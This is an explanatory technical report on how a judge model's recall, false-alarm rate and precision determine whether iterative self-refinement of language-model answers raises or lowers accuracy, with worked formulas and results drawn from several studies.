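# Precision and recall of the judge in iterative self-refinement

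## The refine loop and the two kinds of error a judge can make

Iterative self-refinement is a way to improve a language model's answers without training it further (a language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT). The model writes an answer, a checker comments on it, and the model revises the answer using the comment. This cycle, called the refine loop, can run once or many times. The checker is often the same model with a separate instruction to read the whole answer and decide whether it is wrong. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM-as-a-judge, or a judge.

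The judge doesn't see the correct answer, so it makes two kinds of mistakes. It can criticise a right answer or pass a wrong one. Judges differ a great deal in which mistake they tend to make, and the two affect the final answers differently.

### One round of the loop

*SSR* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a short problem to illustrate its step-level checker, which splits an answer into steps and checks each one separately. The problem is to find the distance from the origin to the point (x, y), given that x + y = 13 and xy = 24. Suppose the model reasons that x and y are the roots of t² − 13t + 24 = 0, factors the left side as (t − 3)(t − 8), and concludes that the point is (3, 8) and the distance is √73, about 8.5. The factoring is wrong because 3 and 8 multiply to 24 but add up to 11, not 13.

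The judge now receives the problem and the answer. In Shi and colleagues' prompt for whole-answer judging, it first explains its assessment and then gives a score from 0 (certain the answer is wrong) to 5 (certain it is right). Suppose it comments that the factoring fails because 3 + 8 is 11, not the required 13, and gives a score of 1. The model then sees the problem, its old answer and the comment, and writes a new answer. A good revision drops the factoring and uses x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy = 169 − 48 = 121, so the distance is 11.

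A common rule for ending the loop is to stop once the judge accepts the answer, with a cap on the number of rounds in case it never does. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used this rule in one version of their loop in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. The judge had to begin its feedback with YES or NO to indicate whether the solution was correct, and the loop ended at the first YES or after ten rounds. Shi and colleagues ran their basic loop for a fixed three rounds. Under the first rule, any answer the judge accepts is final and any answer it criticises is rewritten, so a mistaken verdict takes effect at once.

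The method goes back to *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each write, criticise and revise their own output on seven tasks, for at most four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but hardly changed on math word problems (GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%). Those models are long out of date, but Self-Refine is still the baseline for newer methods.

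The basic refine loop has had mixed results with later models. Shi and colleagues tested it on the math questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. The loop raised GPT-5-mini's score from 16.2% to 18.6% but lowered the larger GPT-5's score from 28.0% to 26.6%.

### Four outcomes, four measures

A flag is a verdict that an answer is wrong. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that flags 12 of the 40 wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones flags about one correct answer (2% of 60 is 1.2).

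| | Flagged as wrong | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 (caught errors) | 28 (missed errors) | 40 |
| Correct answers | 1.2 (false alarms) | 58.8 (rightly passed) | 60 |
| Total | 13.2 | 86.8 | 100 |

*Recall* (r), also called coverage, is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, here 12/40, or 30%. The *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of correct answers that the judge flags, here 1.2/60, or 2%. Many papers report its complement, *specificity*, which is 1 − f, or 98%. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 12/13.2, or about 91%. Recall and the false-alarm rate each use counts from a single row of the table, whereas precision uses counts from both rows.

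This judge misses 70% of the errors, but ten out of eleven answers it flags are wrong. Samanta and colleagues found a similar judge when they had eight open models check their own first answers on six benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had a recall of 21% and a specificity of 97%. The smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, had a recall of 77% but a specificity of only 43%. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, had a recall of 88% and a specificity of 92%, so high recall doesn't always come with low specificity.

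Low recall also seems to explain why Self-Refine barely improved math results. Madaan and colleagues report that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of math cases, though about 25% of its first answers were wrong. Even if all of its roughly 6 objections per 100 answers had identified real errors, its recall would have been under a quarter. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

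A fourth measure, *AUROC*, applies when the judge gives a score and someone still has to decide which scores to flag. On a 0-to-5 scale, flagging every score below 5 catches more errors but raises more false alarms than flagging only 0 and 1. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, and AUROC is the area under it. It is also the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

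A judge that gives only verdicts has a single point on the ROC curve, and the area under the curve is (1 + r − f)/2. For the judge in the table, the area is only 0.64 even though 91% of its objections are right, because AUROC measures how well a judge ranks all the answers, including the large majority that this judge never flags. A refine loop runs at one cut-off, so AUROC alone is not enough to tell how useful a judge will be in the loop.

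### Precision moves with starting accuracy

Let p be the starting accuracy, the share of answers that are correct before revision. The judge rightly flags a share r(1 − p) of all answers and wrongly flags a share f·p, so

precision = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + f·p).

If the same judge checks answers from a source that is right 90% of the time, 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 3 of them. It also flags an average of 1.8 of the 90 correct answers. Its precision is therefore 3/4.8, or about 63%, down from 91%, even though its recall r and false-alarm rate f haven't changed. Precision falls because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to flag by mistake. The ratio of caught errors to false alarms is (r/f) × (1 − p)/p, where p is the source's accuracy. Since r/f is 15 for this judge, most of its flags are false alarms once p passes 15/16, or about 94%.

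*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this effect. The task was to edit drawings written in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in code, according to an instruction such as removing the teeth from a shark. One of the checkers examined nothing and always returned the sentence "The customization is not applied, please apply it." Its recall and false-alarm rate are therefore both 100%, whichever model does the editing, and its precision is the share of edits that are wrong. That precision is near 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, which got about 75 of 100 edits right at the first attempt, and nearly 80% for a weaker Qwen model, which got 20 to 24 right. Qwen improved about as much with this fixed complaint as it did when judging its own edits, while Gemini got worse. The two models may also react differently to criticism, so precision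 may not fully explain the difference, but Reux and colleagues also point to Gemini's higher starting level and the risk of spoiling edits that were already right.

The same arithmetic can give a bad judge high precision. The small LLaMA model that Samanta and colleagues tested flagged 57% of its own correct answers. But only about 24% of its initial answers were correct, and these figures imply a precision of roughly 80%, close to that of the cautious 14-billion-parameter Qwen, whose initial accuracy was about 57%. Precision is therefore a poor measure of a judge unless the initial accuracy is also reported.

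Recall and the false-alarm rate can stay the same when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, but in practice they often shift, because a change in accuracy usually comes with a change in the model writing the answers or in the questions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong math answers written by the weak Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to make surface errors such as contradicting themselves, whereas a strong model's wrong answer is internally consistent and carries an early mistake through to the end.

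Question difficulty mainly affected false alarms. Judges often work out their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems that solution is more often wrong, so they reject correct answers that disagree with it.

The fall from 91% to 63% therefore probably understates the loss of precision when accuracy rises because a better model is answering. If recall also fell by a factor of four, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the example would catch 0.75 errors per 100 answers and raise 1.8 false alarms, a precision of 29%. That figure is slightly too low, since Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept correct answers from stronger models a little more readily. If accuracy rises because the questions got easier, the false-alarm rate should also fall, and precision may drop less.

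### The same words with the opposite meaning

In this report, a "positive" is an answer the judge flags as wrong, so a false positive is a correct answer flagged as wrong. Many papers instead call an answer positive when the judge accepts it.

| What happens | Term here | Term where "positive" means accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer passes | missed error (false negative) | false positive |
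| The checker rejects a correct answer | false alarm (false positive) | false negative |
| Share of wrong answers rejected | recall | true negative rate, or specificity |
| Share of correct answers accepted | specificity | true positive rate, or recall |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) follow the second usage in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They study resampling, where a model writes fresh solutions to a coding problem until one passes a set of tests, and their "false positives" are incorrect solutions that pass. They argue that these limit accuracy however many samples the model draws, while rejecting a correct solution matters less because the model can write another. The limit they describe therefore comes from missed errors, not false alarms. Their reason for tolerating wrongful rejections does not carry over to a refine loop, where a rejected correct answer goes back for rewriting.

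The TikZ study is even easier to misread because Reux and colleagues count a perfect edit as the positive case. They describe their judges as having high recall and limited precision, meaning that the judges accepted too much. In the terms used here, the same description would suggest a checker that complains too much. When Gemini judged its own edits from the code alone, its "recall" was 0.967, which means a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Its reported precision of 0.683 is the share of accepted edits that were perfect. Zhou and colleagues also treat acceptance as positive, while Samanta and colleagues count wrong answers as the positives, as do Shi and colleagues when they grade their judges.

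### Three jobs under the name of feedback

The comment on the distance problem did more than say the answer was wrong. Feedback usually combines three jobs: deciding that an answer is wrong, saying where it went wrong, and saying how to fix it. Li (2026) makes nearly the same distinctions in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, where detection means predicting whether a solution is correct, localization means naming the step where the first error occurs, and correction means producing a new solution with the right answer. Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate, as defined above, measure only detection.

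In the example, "the answer is wrong" would have been enough for detection. "The factoring is wrong" adds the location, but that might not have helped much, because t² − 13t + 24 has no whole-number factors. A model that tries the factoring again may produce (t − 2)(t − 12), which is one of the failed attempts in Shi and colleagues' diagram. The advice to compute (x + y)² − 2xy does help, because it gives the model a different step to take. Madaan and colleagues asked for both kinds of detail when they prompted for feedback that was "specific", identifying the phrases to change, and "actionable", containing a concrete step likely to improve the output.

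Showing a model where its answer may be wrong seems to help a little. In an experiment in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told only that its answer was incorrect fixed 16.9% of its errors. Hints marking the most suspect stretches of text raised that to 19.9%, and hints marking suspect steps raised it to 19.1%. The gain is small, and more than 80% of errors stayed unfixed in all three cases.

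Some newer methods leave out the judge's comment or verdict. *ReVISE* (2025) trains a model to follow its answer with a marker that either ends the output or starts a revision, so the model gives a verdict without a comment. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trains a model to revise under a general instruction to review and improve its solution, without telling it whether the solution was right. Every answer gets revised, so the model has to detect any errors while rewriting.

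Reux and colleagues also tried a checker that returned only a score, with no advice. It computed the score by comparing the edited drawing with drawings that human raters had marked as perfect, which are not available outside an experiment. With this checker Gemini reached 85 perfect edits out of 100, the best result in the study. Qwen gained only about 2 edits from it and did better with written comments from Gemini. The stronger model mostly needed an accurate decision about when to stop, while the weaker one needed guidance. Reux and colleagues recommend measuring a checker's ability to decide when to stop separately from its ability to give guidance. Neither ability determines how many caught errors the revision repairs or how many wrongly criticised answers it damages.

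## Why a judge that misses most errors can still help

Calculating final accuracy from a judge's verdicts requires two more rates. The *repair rate* (u) is the share of flagged wrong answers that are correct after revision. The *damage rate* (d) is the share of flagged correct answers that are wrong after revision.

Suppose the model revises only the answers the judge flags and leaves the rest alone. A share 1 − p of the answers is wrong, the judge flags a share r of those, and the revision repairs a share u of the flagged ones. Likewise, a share p is correct, the judge flags a share f of those, and the revision spoils a share d of the flagged ones. Nothing else can move the score in one round, so

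change in accuracy = (1 − p)·r·u − p·f·d.

In the earlier example (p = 60%, r = 30%, f = 2%), the judge catches 12 errors and raises 1.2 false alarms per 100 answers. If revision repairs 40% of the caught errors and damages 20% of the wrongly criticised answers, it fixes 4.8 answers and makes 0.24 wrong. Accuracy rises by about 4.6 points, to 64.6%.

The 28 errors that the judge missed don't change the score, because those answers were wrong before the round and are still wrong after it. Only a false alarm can lower the score. The missed errors do greatly limit the gain, since with the same repair rate, a judge that flagged all 40 errors and no correct answers would have raised the score by 16 points.

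*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) measured a case with similar proportions. Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems, and Qwen 2.5 picked one. Compared with always keeping the baseline answer, Qwen's choices corrected about 12% of the wrong answers and replaced about 1.6% of the right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0%, even though nearly nine in ten wrong answers stayed wrong. Qwen chose between finished answers rather than prompting a revision, but the gains and losses add up in the same way.

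### Break-even precision

The formula is easier to interpret per flag. Let F be the share of all answers that the judge flags. A fraction of those flags equal to the precision lands on wrong answers, and the rest land on correct ones, so

change in accuracy = F × [precision·u − (1 − precision)·d].

The bracket is the average gain from acting on one flag. It is positive when

precision > d/(u + d),

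and the right-hand side is the break-even precision. In the example it is 0.2/0.6, or 33%, and the judge's precision is 91%. If repair and damage were equally likely, the judge would need a precision above 50%. If revision repaired 10% of caught errors and damaged 40% of wrongly criticised answers, it would need 80%.

Recall doesn't appear in this condition. At a given precision, it affects only the number of flags, so the change in accuracy is proportional to recall. If we halve both r and f in the example, to 15% and 1%, the judge catches 6 errors and raises 0.6 false alarms per 100 answers. Its precision is still 91%, and the gain halves to 2.3 points. A judge that caught only 1% of errors at the same precision would still raise accuracy by about 0.15 points.

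A gain that small is hardly worth the extra computation. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) use the same one-round formula but count revision as worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by at least one point. They set this threshold because a judge can often exceed the break-even precision by flagging only the most suspicious answers, but the gain shrinks towards zero as flags become rare. In one of their simulated cases, the starting accuracy was 74%, the repair rate 28% and the damage rate 96%, so the break-even precision was 77%. A judge with a respectable AUROC of 0.80 could gain at most 0.26 points at any cut-off.

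A high repair rate makes the condition much easier to meet. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a checker that looks up a model's chemical claims in databases. When a claim fails the check, the model receives the reference value, and it repairs 80–97% of the caught errors. With a repair rate u of 90%, the break-even precision would be only 53%, even if every false alarm ruined a correct answer.

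On formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), this checker caught only 19% of the errors during the loop, but the share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 24%. That drop is slightly larger than the formula's maximum of 5.7 points (31% × 19% × 97%), which assumes no damage. The difference is probably due to chance, because the corrected runs generated new answers instead of starting from the stored ones. Qwen3-235B, one of the models in the study, got 59% of its formation energies wrong. The checker caught none of the 57 errors, so its recall was zero, and the net improvement was one answer.

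Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which flagged values that varied when the model answered repeatedly. Recall on formation energies rose to about 94% where the values were readable, but the error rate did not fall. The extra recall helped little because the average flag led to almost no improvement: the new flags came without a reference value, and their precision on Claude Sonnet 5's answers was 28%.

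### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the model changes only the answers the judge flags, which is true if the loop stops when the judge accepts an answer. If the model rewrites every answer, it may also fix errors the judge missed or spoil correct answers the judge passed, and the formula would need a term for each effect.

For a single judge, the formula is exact if u and d are both measured on the answers that this judge flagged. Using the same rates for another judge or cut-off assumes that they don't depend on which judge or cut-off produced the flag. That is doubtful, since blatant errors may be easier both to find and to fix, and a detailed comment may change an answer more than a bare verdict.

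Reitich found a large effect of this kind in a programming test. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model, Mistral. The damage rate rose from 8% to 28% with the same programs and the same core instruction. If the repair rate had been 40% in both cases, the break-even precision would have gone from 16% to 41%. (The experiment included no failing programs, so it could not measure repair.)

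The mix of problem difficulty also affects how well the estimated rates predict accuracy. Reitich estimated the rates on two sets of arithmetic problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. The average error was under one point when the third set had the same mix of difficulty, and about seven points when it contained only one difficulty level. Estimating separate rates for each level roughly halved the larger error.

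### Counting corrections and corruptions

Many experiments have no separate flag. The model simply answers again, and the researcher can see only which answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Reitich calls the share of wrong answers that become right the correction rate, and the share of right answers that become wrong the corruption rate. In a loop that revises only flagged answers, these are r·u and f·d. Accuracy rises exactly when

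correction rate > corruption rate × p/(1 − p).

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of correct answers per wrong answer at the start. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Because the correction rate can't exceed 100%, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5%, always lowers accuracy when the starting accuracy is 95%.

Reitich illustrates the accounting with 500 arithmetic problems. Two models each answered every problem alone, then answered it again after seeing the other model's worked solution.

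| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 81 | 327 |
| Corrected | 32 (40%) | 263 (80%) |
| Right at first | 419 | 173 |
| Corrupted | 114 (27%) | 10 (6%) |
| Accuracy | 83.8% → 67.4% | 34.6% → 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 started with about 5.2 correct answers for each wrong one, so at a corruption rate of 27% it would have needed an impossible correction rate of about 141% to break even. Mistral's poor solutions and Llama 3.2's high starting accuracy both contributed to this. With the same correction and corruption rates, a model starting at Mistral's accuracy of 34.6% would have gained about 16 points.

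No judge chose which problems to solve again, so this experiment is equivalent to flagging every answer. The precision of that policy is the share of answers that were wrong at first, which was 16% for Llama 3.2 and 65% for Mistral. The break-even precision was 41% for Llama 3.2 and 7% for Mistral. A judge could have made Mistral's solutions useful to Llama 3.2 by flagging a set of answers of which more than 41% were wrong, provided the two rates stayed the same for those answers.

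In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports a case where revising every answer lowered a model's score but revising only selected answers raised it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and 72.3% when it revised every answer. The score rose to 86.0% when a small trained classifier chose which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the classifier was tuned without the test questions.

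### GPT-4 with and without false alarms

The best-known negative result on self-correction follows the same arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 200 grade-school math problems, and it solved 191. When they had it review its work and answer again with no outside information, it got 183 right.

Reitich points out that the two totals show only that GPT-4 corrupted eight more answers than it corrected. Nine answers were wrong at first, so it may have corrected anywhere from none to nine of them and corrupted between eight and seventeen correct ones.

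Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so GPT-4 never revised a correct answer. This time the number of correct answers rose to 195. Since no correct answer could change, GPT-4 must have fixed exactly four of the nine errors.

In this version the answer key serves as the judge, and its false-alarm rate is zero. The term p·f·d is therefore zero, precision is 100% at any starting accuracy, and the change in accuracy is (1 − p)·r·u, which can't be negative. The key also had perfect recall, but that wasn't necessary to avoid a loss. At the same repair rate, a judge that never raised a false alarm and caught only three of the nine errors would have gained about 1.3 answers, whereas GPT-4 lost eight without the key. Huang and colleagues concluded that preventing changes from right to wrong is "the key to ensuring the success of self-correction."

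The gap between the two versions was far wider for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on its own and rose to 89.7% with the answer key. Some of that rise probably comes from elimination, because a model that learns its choice was wrong has fewer options left.

### Better models leave less room for false alarms

The same judge can be helpful or harmful depending on the starting accuracy. The table below uses the judge from the first example, with r = 30%, f = 2%, u = 40% and d = 20% throughout.

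| Starting accuracy | Correct answers per wrong one | Precision | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 91% | +4.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 83% | +2.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 63% | +0.8 |
| 95% | 19 | 44% | +0.2 |
| 98% | 49 | 23% | −0.2 |

The break-even precision is 33% in every row, but the judge's actual precision falls as accuracy rises, dropping below 33% at about 97% accuracy. To stay above break-even as accuracy rises, the judge has to distinguish wrong answers from right ones better. Its ratio r/f must exceed (p/(1 − p)) × (d/u).

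Current models reach the table's bottom row on some very hard tests. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the top level of a benchmark of research-level math problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. With the repair and damage rates in the table, a judge for these answers would need r/f above 24.5 to help. It could flag at most 1.2% of the correct answers if it caught 30% of the errors, and only about 4% even if it caught every error. A perfect judge would add just 0.8 points. Holding r fixed, as the table does, is also optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges caught far fewer of a strong model's errors.

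Whether a judge helps depends on the task as well as the model, because a model's starting accuracy varies between tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, which is only about 2.7 successes for each failure. A judge that does harm on the math problems could help there if its error rates were similar.

Zhang's results for 29 open models include models that started with very high and very low accuracy. Phi-4-reasoning-plus first solved 1,220 of 1,319 grade-school math problems. Revising every answer repaired 27% of its errors and damaged only 2.5% of its correct answers, but that meant 27 answers were repaired and 31 were damaged. Llama-3.1-8B damaged 19% of its correct answers on the same problems and still gained 25.5 points, because it started at 17.4% and had many more errors to repair.

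The Llama gain may reflect less improvement in reasoning than it appears to. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, and a score of 17.4% on grade-school math suggests there were many. Chen and colleagues found that revision often just puts an answer into a form the scoring program can read. In their largest apparent gain, 14.5 points for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on a multiple-choice test, only 0.8 points came from questions where both the old and the new answer were readable. With formatting effects excluded, perfect choices about which revisions to keep would have added at most about 3.6 points for models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, compared with the better of two simple policies, revising everything or revising nothing.

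At 100% starting accuracy there are no errors to find, so higher recall cannot help. The formula reduces to −f·d, and the loop can only lower accuracy. Polat and colleagues saw this when they tested their database checker on 35 physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both started with every constant right, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished with one wrong (97%) and GPT-5.5 with two wrong (94%). Differences that small could be chance, but every loss followed a false alarm. They traced the problem to an outdated convention in the checker's reference data for one constant, and correcting it eliminated the losses for both models.

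## When a noisier checker that finds more errors is better

When some starting answers are wrong, a checker that finds more of the errors can improve accuracy more, even if it raises more false alarms. The judge from the earlier examples flags 30% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones, while a broader checker might flag 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, the broader checker catches 32 errors and raises 12 false alarms, while the judge catches 12 errors and raises 1.2 false alarms. With a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 20%, accuracy rises by 10.4 points with the broader checker and by 4.6 points with the judge.

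### The precision of the extra flags

Give the judge's rates the subscript 1 and the broad checker's the subscript 2. Subtracting one gain from the other in the one-round formula gives

advantage of the broad checker = (1 − p)(r₂ − r₁)·u − p(f₂ − f₁)·d.

Write E for the extra errors caught, (1 − p)(r₂ − r₁), and A for the extra false alarms, p(f₂ − f₁). The broad checker wins when E·u > A·d. Adding E·d to both sides and rearranging gives

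E/(E + A) > d/(u + d).

The left side is the precision of the extra flags, and the right side is the same break-even precision as before. The table applies the rule to three cases, with counts per 100 answers and u = 40%.

| Starting accuracy, damage rate | Extra errors caught | Extra false alarms | Precision of extra flags | Break-even precision | Change with judge | Change with broad checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
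| 60%, 20% | 20 | 10.8 | 65% | 33% | +4.6 | +10.4 |
| 90%, 20% | 5 | 16.2 | 24% | 33% | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 60%, 80% | 20 | 10.8 | 65% | 67% | +3.8 | +3.2 |

In the last row, the broad checker's overall precision is 32/44, or 73%. That is above break-even, so using it is better than using no checker. But the 73% average includes a batch of flags as good as the judge's. The flags it adds beyond those are right only 65% of the time, slightly below break-even, so the judge alone does better.

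With a damage rate of 20%, the broad checker raises accuracy more than the judge does when starting accuracy is below about 85%. Between 85% and 89%, it still raises accuracy, but by less than the judge does. Above 89%, it lowers accuracy.

The rule applies even if the broad checker doesn't flag everything the judge flags, because E and A are net differences. But it assumes the same repair and damage rates for both checkers. If the broad checker instead repeated all of the judge's flags and revision repaired only 10% of the extra errors, switching to it in the first row would lose about 0.2 points instead of gaining 5.8.

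### Lowering the judge's threshold

The judge could flag more answers. If it scores answers from 0 (certainly wrong) to 5 (certainly right), the loop can reject scores of 1 as well as 0. Suppose the judge's scores give the following results at a starting accuracy of 60%.

| Scores flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Precision of added flags | Change, d = 20% | Change, d = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
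| 0 | 30% | 2% | 91% | 91% | +4.6 | +3.8 |
| 0–1 | 60% | 20% | 67% | 53% | +7.2 | 0.0 |
| 0–2 | 90% | 40% | 60% | 50% | +9.6 | −4.8 |
| 0–3 | 100% | 50% | 57% | 40% | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Broad checker | 80% | 20% | 73% | – | +10.4 | +3.2 |

The objection is mostly right for this judge. At the lower damage rate, a better cut-off closes nearly all of the gap to the broad checker, so a fair comparison has to use each checker's best cut-off.

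The recall and false-alarm columns give points on the judge's ROC curve, and the area under that curve (AUROC) is 0.83. The broad checker gives only verdicts, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80. Despite its lower AUROC, the broad checker does better at d = 20%. The judge's larger area comes partly from cut-offs with many false alarms, where it catches every error. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the judge catches 60% of errors and the broad checker catches 80%.

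On the ROC graph, points that give the same change in accuracy lie on a straight line with slope (p/(1 − p)) × (d/u). The best cut-off is the point on the highest such line. The slope is 0.75 when d = 20% and 3 when d = 80%. A steeper slope tends to put the best cut-off further to the left, where there are fewer false alarms.

A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall for the same cut-offs. Unlike the ROC curve, it shifts with starting accuracy. Lowering the threshold helps only while the precision of the *added* flags is above break-even. Lowering it until overall precision reaches break-even goes too far. When d = 80%, flagging only scores of 0 gains 3.8 points. Flagging scores of 1 as well lowers overall precision to exactly 67%, the break-even value, and the net change is zero.

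Many judges have no useful threshold left to lower. One that answers only YES or NO has a single operating point, unless someone runs it several times and counts the votes. Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. In the TikZ study, Reux and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 100 because their judges gave perfect scores too readily on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, when Gemini judged Qwen's edits from the code alone, only 53% of the edits with a perfect score were perfect. The loop already rejected everything below a perfect score, so the only stricter policy was to reject every edit.

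A finer scale may not fix this. Reux and colleagues also tried a checker that listed the properties the edited drawing should have, tested each one separately and averaged the results. Its scores were more spread out, but it was worse at telling perfect edits from flawed ones.

### Errors the first checker cannot see

Loosening the threshold for flagging adds answers in order of the judge's scores, lowest first. If the judge gives a wrong answer the top score of 5, the loop can flag it only by flagging every answer. A second checker that fails on different answers can catch that error while flagging fewer correct ones.

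Suppose the second checker has the same 30% recall and 2% false-alarm rate as the judge, and the loop revises any answer that either one flags. If both flag the same answers, the second checker adds nothing. If their flags are statistically independent, it catches 30% of the 28 errors the judge missed, or 8.4 more. If it catches only errors the judge missed, it adds 12, which doubles the number caught. Its recall, precision and AUROC are the same in all three cases, so a better measure of its usefulness is its recall on the errors the judge missed, weighed against the false alarms it adds.

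Some evidence suggests that models with different habits make more useful checkers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checkers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Checkers from a different model family generally brought larger gains than a model checking itself. The study measured similarity between a solver and a checker rather than between two checkers, so it supports the argument only indirectly. Still, it suggests that when a model already judges itself in the loop, the second checker should come from another family.

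Stronger reasoning models may already get much of the benefit of self-checking before the loop begins. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also gained almost nothing from checking themselves again, probably because the remaining errors were ones the same model had already missed when checking.

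### Why F1 and AUROC can pick the wrong checker

*F1*, the most common single score for a checker, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the checker catches C of W wrong answers and raises N flags in total, F1 = 2C/(N + W). At a starting accuracy of 60%, the judge from the first table has an F1 of 0.45 and the broad checker has 0.76. At 90%, the judge has 0.41 and the broad checker 0.44. The judge's AUROC, at its single cut-off, is 0.64 and the broad checker's is 0.80. Both measures rank the broad checker first in all three cases, but the judge does better in two of them.

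Neither F1 nor AUROC depends on u or d, and AUROC doesn't depend on the starting accuracy either. F1 does, but the break-even precision it implies is arbitrary. Extra flags raise F1 whenever their precision exceeds half of the current F1. At 90% starting accuracy, half of the judge's F1 is about 20%. The broad checker's extra flags are right 24% of the time, which is enough to raise F1 but well below the 33% that the loop needs.

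*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, matched the original problem in ordinary language. About three quarters of the 7,030 statements were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 both had an F1 of 0.858. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 99.8% of the wrong statements and GPT-5.2 caught 89.9%, but the published figures imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 also rejected about 97% of the correct ones, against 58% for GPT-5.2. The precision of DeepSeek-V3.2's extra flags works out at about 43%. If repair and damage rates were the same for both models, DeepSeek-V3.2 would be the better checker in a loop with a break-even precision of 30% and the worse one at 60%.

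The ranking also depends on what the system does with a rejected answer. If the system resamples until an answer is accepted, and all problems are equally hard, final accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct. At 90% starting accuracy, the judge accepts 88.2 correct and 7 wrong answers per 100, so accuracy would reach 92.6%. The broad checker accepts 72 correct and 2 wrong ones, so accuracy would reach 97.3%, even though this checker lowered accuracy in the refine loop.

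Lu and colleagues call this improvement over the starting accuracy "verifier gain". It predicted the results of real resampling better as they raised the limit from three tries to ten, whereas a checker's plain accuracy did not predict them reliably. Missed errors matter less with few tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, with N tries, missed errors reduce the success rate by at most N times the average share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers on average, missed errors lower the success rate by at most two percentage points with two tries.

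### Checkers compared inside a loop

A few studies report both how well checkers detect errors and how much accuracy changes when a model acts on their comments. Samanta and colleagues compared two checkers on the same initial answers. One was an ordinary judge that saw the whole answer. The other wrote questions about specific facts and calculations, answered them without seeing the solution, then judged the solution against those answers. When a checker flagged an answer, the model looked for the first faulty step and continued from just before it, with the checker's comments available. The table shows results for four of the eight models, with recall and false-alarm rate measured on the first check.

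| Model | Judge: recall / false alarms | Change (points) | Question-based: recall / false alarms | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85% / 11% | +19.6 | 79% / 9% | +15.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21% / 3% | +0.6 | 52% / 10% | +1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43% / 5% | +0.7 | 46% / 8% | +3.7 |
| LLaMA 70B | 42% / 9% | +0.6 | 43% / 7% | +3.9 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the noisier checker led to final accuracy 3.7 points higher. The model got about 58% of the problems right at first, so the judge's extra flags had a precision of roughly two thirds. These flags caught only about 2.5 more errors per 100 answers, so even repairing all of those errors in one round would not account for the full gain. The later rounds or the wording of the comments must also have contributed.

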